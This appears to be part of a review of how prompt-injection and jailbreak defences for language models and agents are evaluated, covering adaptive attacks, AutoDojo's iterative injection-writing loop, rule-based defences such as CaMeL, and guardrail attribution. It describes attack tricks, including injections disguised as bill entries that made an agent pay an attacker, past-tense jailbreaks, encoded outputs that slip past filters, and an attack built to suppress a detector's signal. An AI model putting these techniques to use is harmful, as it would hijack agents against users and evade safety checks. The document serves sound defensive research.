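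A filter is more dependable when it has something definite to look for, because a program can search an answer for a known password more easily than it can recognise harmful advice. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups for protecting secrets against an attacker that adapted over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but ordinary program code that checked the model's answers allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. Even so, Mazeika and colleagues note that a jailbroken model may help a user get past an output filter by encoding its answer.

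### Expert testing or simpler goals

Nasr and colleagues conclude that testing language-model defences should resemble computer security, where skilled people design attacks for one particular system. Automated attacks on image models were so effective that researchers could largely rely on them. Automated attacks on language models are slower and less reliable, and they often do worse than a determined person.

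Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, start from the same weakness in automated attacks but propose a different remedy. They argue that researchers try to measure too much at once. A typical jailbreak test needs a varied collection of harmful requests, an attack program and a language model to judge the answers, and changing any of these can alter the result. HarmBench, for instance, counts reproducing copyrighted text as a failure, although some developers never trained their models to refuse it.

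One of the best checks in image research is to run an attack with no limit on how much it can change the image, because a failure shows that the tester made a mistake. This check doesn't work for language models, because attacks on them already have no limit on what they may write, and automated ones still often fail.

Schwinn and colleagues want some research to use narrower goals that a simple program can check, such as whether a model can be made to use a slur. They suggest training a model to withhold a secret key unless the prompt contains a particular trigger. Because the trigger exists, testers know that a successful attack is possible. Zimmermann and colleagues did something similar when they planted adversarial examples in image classifiers. Schwinn and colleagues also call for public leaderboards, open models and attacks with published code.

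The main objection to simplified tests, which Schwinn and colleagues discuss themselves, is that progress on them may not carry over to real systems. People discovered that rewriting a harmful request in the past tense was enough to jailbreak most leading models, which automated attacks had missed. A model might also do well on a test involving slurs and still give dangerous advice. Models may improve so quickly that the results of a simplified test are soon out of date.

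Expert testing is realistic but hard to repeat. The reinforcement-learning attacks by Nasr and colleagues used a private model that outsiders can't obtain, and nobody can hold the same competition twice. The result also depends heavily on the attacker. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested several defences on a small open model, Qwen3-4B, and found that the average attack success rate rose from 21.7% with the best static attacks to 41.8% with the best adaptive ones. The 2025 study found the same kind of gap, but a much larger one. The difference could come from the models, the defences or the attackers' skill.

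Schwinn and colleagues predicted in February 2025 that few outsiders would re-test language-model defences, because attacks on large models take so much time and computing power. The twelve-defence study appeared eight months later, but its team included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *AttriGuard* (2026), which proposes a defence for agents, reports both static and adaptive results but limits the adaptive test to 61 randomly chosen cases because of the expense. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) found that designers of newer defences, which control an agent's actions from outside the model, still mostly reported results on fixed attacks.

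The two remedies are compatible, since Schwinn and colleagues still consider adaptive attacks crucial and both groups want designers to release their systems. Expert testing is more relevant evidence for a claim that a defence protects real users. Simpler goals are better for checking whether an attack program works at all, which testers need to know before they can interpret its failures.

*RAISED* (2026), another defence against prompt injection, was tested with an adaptive attack program, but for most combinations of model and defence the program's reward stayed at exactly zero, so it had nothing to learn from. The paper states that a failed run "is not evidence of adaptive robustness" and claims protection only against static attacks. Running the program first on a model with a known trigger would have tested whether it could find a weakness that was certainly there. The trigger would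 have to be one that an attacker can approach step by step, because no program could find a long random password by improving on near misses.

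## Attacks generated afresh for each defence, 2025 to 2026

Since 2025, researchers have tried to make adaptive tests routine by having language models write the attacks.

### Agents that read a defence's code

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) measures whether language models can break image defences without help. An agent receives the paper and code for a defence and must produce altered images that fool the defended classifier. A program can score the attack without a human judge by counting the altered images that the classifier gets wrong.

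The benchmark contains 24 exercises from a Google course on testing robustness, which rewrites published defences as short, clear programs, and 51 real implementations. To find the real implementations, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (preprint, March 2025) searched more than 600,000 papers, picked out 211 that proposed distinct defences with public code, and got the code from 46 of them to run. The benchmark therefore omits defences whose code they could not run.

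| Agent | Exercises broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Best single agent on real defences, March 2025 | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best ensemble of agents, July 2025 | 87% | 37% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 did about equally well on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real defences. The exercises are therefore a poor measure of how well an agent handles long, badly documented research code. All these results come from models released by mid-2025, and newer models would probably break more.

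An agent's failure to break a defence is weak evidence that the defence is sound, because later analysis has shown many peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective. The benchmark's designers count more than thirty such image defences. Published attacks had already broken some of them, and a model's training data might have included those attacks. This probably didn't inflate the early scores much, because adding the relevant attack paper to the agent's instructions hardly helped.

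Coding assistants can do similar work on defences for language models. In *Locks Tested Without Burglars* (2025), assistants such as Claude Code read the code of three defences against prompt injection, worked out their hidden prompts and assumptions, and wrote attacks tailored to them. Attack success rates rose by up to 50–60%. Two of the three defences, Data Sentinel and MELON, were also among the twelve that Nasr and colleagues broke. Researchers have also begun using programs to search for new attack algorithms that could work on many defences.

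Breaking some defences still takes an attack designed by a person. Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, re-tested a jailbreak detector that monitors a language model's internal values and rejects a prompt only if two warning signals are both high. Its designers had reported an attack success rate of 0% in some settings. Simple changes to the gradient attack GCG did not beat it reliably. Derya and Sunar then designed an objective for the attack that kept one of the two signals low, and the attack succeeded 46.2% of the time on average. They also proposed a replacement defence, which held their best adaptive attack to a 7% success rate, but so far only they have tested it.

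### How AutoDojo writes an injection

In June 2026 Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, released a program that writes new prompt injections for whatever agent and defence it faces. It uses the simulated tasks from AgentDojo and a newer benchmark, AgentDyn. For each place an attacker can write, such as a hotel review, and each goal the attacker might have, the program works as follows:

1. It tries several existing injections and counts the user requests on which each one hijacks the agent.
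2. A language model reads the five best attempts with their scores, and guesses why they worked or failed and what kind of defence is present.
3. The model writes one new injection, usually by improving an earlier attempt or combining two.
4. The program runs the defended agent on the new text and adds the score to the list.

It repeats the last three steps six times and keeps the best new injection. A single text has to work on every request that leads the agent to read it, because a real attacker who posts a hotel review can't know what each reader will ask.

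AutoDojo's simulated attacker learns how many attempts succeeded but not which defence is installed. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *PIPETTE* that machine-learning researchers use "adaptive" for an attacker who knows the defence, while security researchers use it for one who refines an attack over repeated tries. AutoDojo's attacker is adaptive only in the second sense, so an attacker who also knew the defence could do better.

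These results are for agents that use GPT-4o mini, on 389 combinations of user task and attack goal. The stock attack is the fixed message that comes with AgentDojo.

| Defence | How it works | Tasks completed without an attack | Stock attack succeeds | Generated attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text | 59.6% | 51.7% | 46.8% |
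| PromptGuard | Removes suspicious sentences | 63.2% | 54.2% | 49.4% |
| PIGuard | Same | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| Protect AI | Same | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | A language model removes injected instructions | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | Plans the agent's actions and checks departures from the plan | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Progent | Restricts which tools the agent may use, and how | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
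| ROPE | Blocks sensitive actions that use values from untrusted text | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| CaMeL | Runs a program written before the agent reads untrusted text | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

In a test with the stock attack, PIGuard would rank equal to CaMeL, but AutoDojo hijacked the agent PIGuard was protecting in more than a quarter of cases. In one of these attacks, the injected text looked like ordinary entries on a bill. None of it was phrased as an instruction, so PIGuard did not block it and the agent paid the attacker.

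PIGuard also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed by about 23 percentage points. The size of this loss depends on the tasks as well as the defence. With this model, Progent lowered the completion rate by only 3.5 points on AgentDojo, but on AgentDyn it lowered the rate from 46.7% to 6.7%. ROPE kept the rate at 43.3% there and stopped nearly all attacks. ROPE, DRIFT and PIGuard share designers with AutoDojo, so an outside test of ROPE would be more convincing, although the team did report PIGuard's failure.

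A resistant model can make any defence look good, as with GPT-5 Mini in the tests by Nasr and colleagues. Even without a defence, the stock attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time, and the generated attacks 1.8%.

Attacks also tended to succeed more often when the user left more of the decision to outside content. With PIGuard, generated attacks succeeded in 17.3% of cases where the user specified the whole action, 31.1% where the agent had to look up a detail such as the amount of a bill, and 54.2% where that content determined the action. The last figure comes from only four user tasks, and one of the AgentDyn settings did not show this pattern.

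### When the generated attack does worse

The generated attack succeeded less often than the stock message in the table's undefended row and in four others. The gap was larger on Gemini 2.5 Flash without a defence, where the stock message succeeded 50.4% of the time and the generated attacks 34.7%. An adaptive attacker could send the stock message instead, so these results indicate a limited search rather than extra robustness.

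Ma and colleagues required the program to return a new text, even if an old one worked better, because they wanted to measure what generating new texts added. They acknowledge that a real attacker would use whichever text worked best on each target. The stronger result is therefore a better estimate of the risk. For ROPE with GPT-4o mini, this estimate is at least 6.4% rather than 4.4%, and a tester who chose the better attack for each target might find a higher figure.

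If AutoDojo fails in cases where a fixed message succeeds against the undefended agent, it probably misses some successes on defended agents too. Against PIGuard, more rounds of search raised the success rate from 26.0% after two rounds to 28.0% after six and 30.8% after twelve. Nasr and colleagues reached 71% against the same filter with a larger search, though on a different model and a different set of cases.

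When Ma and colleagues gave the program the reason each attempt had failed, along with PIGuard's internal scores, its success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. The program focused on getting past the filter, and its texts no longer persuaded the agent. An attacker can ignore unhelpful information, so this drop also comes from the program's search rather than the defence.

Against most defences, AutoDojo beat four earlier automated attacks given an equal number of tries. On PIGuard, it scored 28.0%, compared with 18.1% for the next best attack. Another attack did better against DRIFT.

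The team also released its generated injections, but a designer who tests a new defence with these saved texts is running a static test. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) offers another shared platform for testing defences, because many that first seemed effective later proved weak against other attacks or data.

### More tries, easier cases or better attacks

A rise from a static to an adaptive result can have causes other than adaptation. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, an earlier paper by the team behind *PIPETTE*, reported that the average highest success rate rose from 21.7% to 41.8% on Qwen3-4B and by 11.5 percentage points on Llama 3.1 8B.

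The static and adaptive success rates come from different sets of cases. The team ran static attacks on 420 cases but, to save computation, ran adaptive attacks on only 40. It chose those 40 mainly because simple attacks had already worked on them when the model had no defence. Suppose a static attack succeeds on 84 of the 420 cases, a rate of 20%. If 20 of those 84 are among the 40, the same attack has a success rate of 50% on the smaller set. Some of the reported rise in success rate may therefore come from easier cases, and running the static attacks on the same 40 would show how much.

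*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li), a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, uses 21 fixed scenarios. In each, a language model attacked an agent for up to 15 rounds, with access to the agent's earlier answers. The attacks succeeded 0–1% of the time when only the first round counted, and 8.3–19.0% of the time over all 15.

This comparison still combines adaptation with repetition. If every try had an independent 1% chance of success, 15 tries would succeed at least once

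1 − 0.99¹⁵ ≈ 14%

of the time. Real chances differ between scenarios, so repetition may explain less than that. A fair control would give the attacker 15 tries without letting it see the answers. The agents also had no memory of earlier rounds, which suits an attacker. A service that remembered failed attempts might block the account before the fifteenth.

The benchmark also shows how much a test's result depends on the attacker and scenario. Three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many different successful attacks as the best one alone. Attacks succeeded at similar overall rates on Claude Opus 4.6 (8.3%) and GPT-5.4 (11.1%), but in one scenario they succeeded 60% of the time on Opus and 7% on GPT-5.4. The 60% is a rough estimate, with a 95% confidence interval from 36% to 80%, because the 945 recorded runs included only about 15 for each model in each scenario.

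### Rules outside the model

Some defences use ordinary program code to limit what an agent can do if hidden instructions fool its model, rather than relying on a model to recognise the attack.

Researchers including two of AgentDojo's designers proposed CaMeL in 2025. It divides the work between two language models. The first receives only the user's request and writes a program to carry it out. The second extracts information from untrusted text but can't use tools. As the program runs, CaMeL records where each value came from and who may see it, and checks these records against fixed rules before every action.

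If a user asks for a summary of an email, text hidden in that email can't add a step that sends money, because the first model wrote the program before anyone opened the email. The text may still change a value the program needs, such as an address. The rules then determine whether a value from that source may be used in that action. The guarantee therefore holds only if the rules and the records of where values came from are correct.

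*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, the June 2026 review of such defences, lists what remains open:

- Injected text can still make a summary false or misleading, since the rules cover only actions.
- Information can leak indirectly, for example through whether the program stops with an error. CaMeL's designers demonstrated two such leaks themselves.
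- A user may paste in text from an attacker, which the system then treats as trusted.
- Some tasks require the agent to act on untrusted text, such as adding a meeting from an email to a calendar. The system may have to ask the user for approval, and people who get many such requests tend to stop reading them.

According to the review, OpenAI's o3 model completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with the CaMeL defence and 84% without it. Ma and colleagues found a much larger drop with GPT-4o mini, from 66.7% to 26.3%. The weaker model may be worse at writing the programs CaMeL needs. Neither attack succeeded against CaMeL with GPT-4o mini, but each succeeded 1.8% of the time with GPT-5.4 mini.

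Most evidence for these defences still comes from fixed attacks, although designers have run some adaptive tests of their own. Progent uses a language model to write and update its rules, and its designers' attacks on that model succeeded about 0.5% to 4.2% of the time. But there is no standard test that outsiders apply to all such systems. The review explains that researchers have not agreed on what it means to adapt an attack to a fixed rule. No wording will make the rule accept a forbidden action, so the attacker has to reach the goal through permitted actions, corrupt the records the rule relies on, or trick the user into approving.

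The review proposes testing these routes against an attacker who knows the rules. It also recommends counting how often the system needs the user's approval, since a defence that passes every hard decision to the user could otherwise look safe.

The paper then applies a small version of the test to Progent, using the open model Qwen2.5-7B. Progent cut average attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%. The average was 2.6% under an adaptive attack, written to mislead the model that updates Progent's rules. As with AutoDojo, the lower figure for the adaptive attack is a sign that the attack was weak. The paper suggests that disguising the instruction may have made the agent less likely to follow it. In one of the three settings, no attack succeeded even without a defence. Excluding that setting, the three averages are about 39%, 6% and 4%. Progent still stopped most attacks, but the share of tasks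 completed under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%.

LaunchSafe, the company behind this test, builds similar tools. AutoDojo adds some outside evidence on Progent and CaMeL. It found low attack success rates against both, but its attacker did not know which defence was in place. Neither study is the test the review calls for. The results so far suggest that fixed rules are harder to get past than filters, but nobody has yet attacked such rules as thoroughly as Nasr and colleagues attacked the twelve earlier defences.

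### Thousands of versions of the same attack

Developers also use generated attacks to train agents. They run an attack program, collect every injection that works and train the agent to resist them. To test whether a more successful attack program produces a better collection, He and colleagues compared two programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 practice cases.

Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke 68.75% of the cases and collected 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and collected 4,282. The team trained agents on each collection in two ways, by rewarding good behaviour (reinforcement learning) and by having the agent copy recorded correct actions. It then tested the agents with three attacks they had not been trained on. The table gives the success rate of the strongest attack on each agent.

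| Agent and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's collection | Trained on PISmith's collection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reward | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, copying | 15.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reward | 25.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, copying | 15.0% | 20.0% |

PISmith's collection produced the weaker agent in three of four comparisons. Only the first difference is large, at 19 hijacked cases out of 40 against 11. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, a news report on the study, notes that the team had chosen those 40 cases because simple attacks already worked on them. The two collections for Llama were almost the same size, at 1,783 and 1,671 injections, so those rows are weak evidence about the effect of size. The study shows that a larger collection does not always train a stronger agent, but not that larger collections are generally worse.

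He and colleagues think the programs kept reusing a few successful tricks, such as telling the agent that the user's task was already finished. Both programs encourage variety, but they measure it by wording or by how predictable the next word is. RL-Hammer's designers had found that their program could satisfy such a measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. KDD'99 also contained far fewer distinct attacks than records, but its copies were easier to count than reworded attacks because a program could look for identical rows.

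To estimate the repetition, He and colleagues had a language model describe the trick in each injection, then reduced the descriptions to a short list of basic strategies. Another model graded, from 0 to 1, how well the list explained attacks from a separate source. As RL-Hammer's Qwen3-4B collection grew, its score levelled off near 0.20, and PISmith's score stopped rising after the first two stages. These plateaus support the explanation, but they measure repetition only indirectly and depend on the models' descriptions and grades.

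Their own program, PIPETTE, gives the attacker an extra reward for a successful strategy that is not yet on the list. PIPETTE scored about 0.60. Agents trained on its attacks were hijacked in 0% to 10% of the 40 cases, even by attackers who could revise their text about 250 times. Those figures come from the designers' own tests.

If an attack program always uses the same trick, a defence that blocks that trick can survive thousands of generated attacks and still be vulnerable to other kinds. The number of attacks in a test is therefore weak evidence of a defence's strength without some measure of how much the attacks differ.

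### Who refused the request

Many chatbots have a guardrail, a separate filter that checks a request before the main model answers. If the guardrail lets a harmful request through, the model may still refuse it because of its own safety training. Papers often report only the combined result, so readers can wrongly credit the guardrail with the model's refusals, and testing with a stronger attack can't correct that mistake.

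Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, separated the two. When a guardrail blocks a request, it returns a fixed message and the model never answers, so a tester can count the two kinds of refusal exactly:

guardrail's share = guardrail blocks ÷ (guardrail blocks + model refusals).

They tested one text guardrail, WildGuard, with two open models and 100 harmful requests in each setting.

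| What the guardrail read | Requests it blocked | Further refusals by the model | Guardrail's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless placeholder, with the request inside an image | 0 | All refusals | 0% |
| The request in the disguised form the attacker sent | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The first two settings can occur in real use. In the first, the guardrail could not read images and so never received the request. The third cannot, because an attacker who disguises a request does not also send the plain version. A tester can create it by accident, since benchmark files often store both versions side by side and the code may pass the wrong one to the defence. Zhang and colleagues checked the code of several other projects for this mistake and found that it was easy to make, but they found no published result that it had inflated.

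The guardrail lowered attack success on the disguised requests by 9 to 20 percentage points compared with the same model without it. With the plain requests, the reduction appeared to be 38 to 59 points, although the attack, models and guardrail were the same in both tests.

The share of attacks that a guardrail blocks can overstate how much harm it prevents, because the model might have refused some of them anyway. Testers therefore need to run the same attacks on the model without the guardrail. They also need to run harmless requests, because a guardrail that blocks everything would score perfectly on attacks alone.
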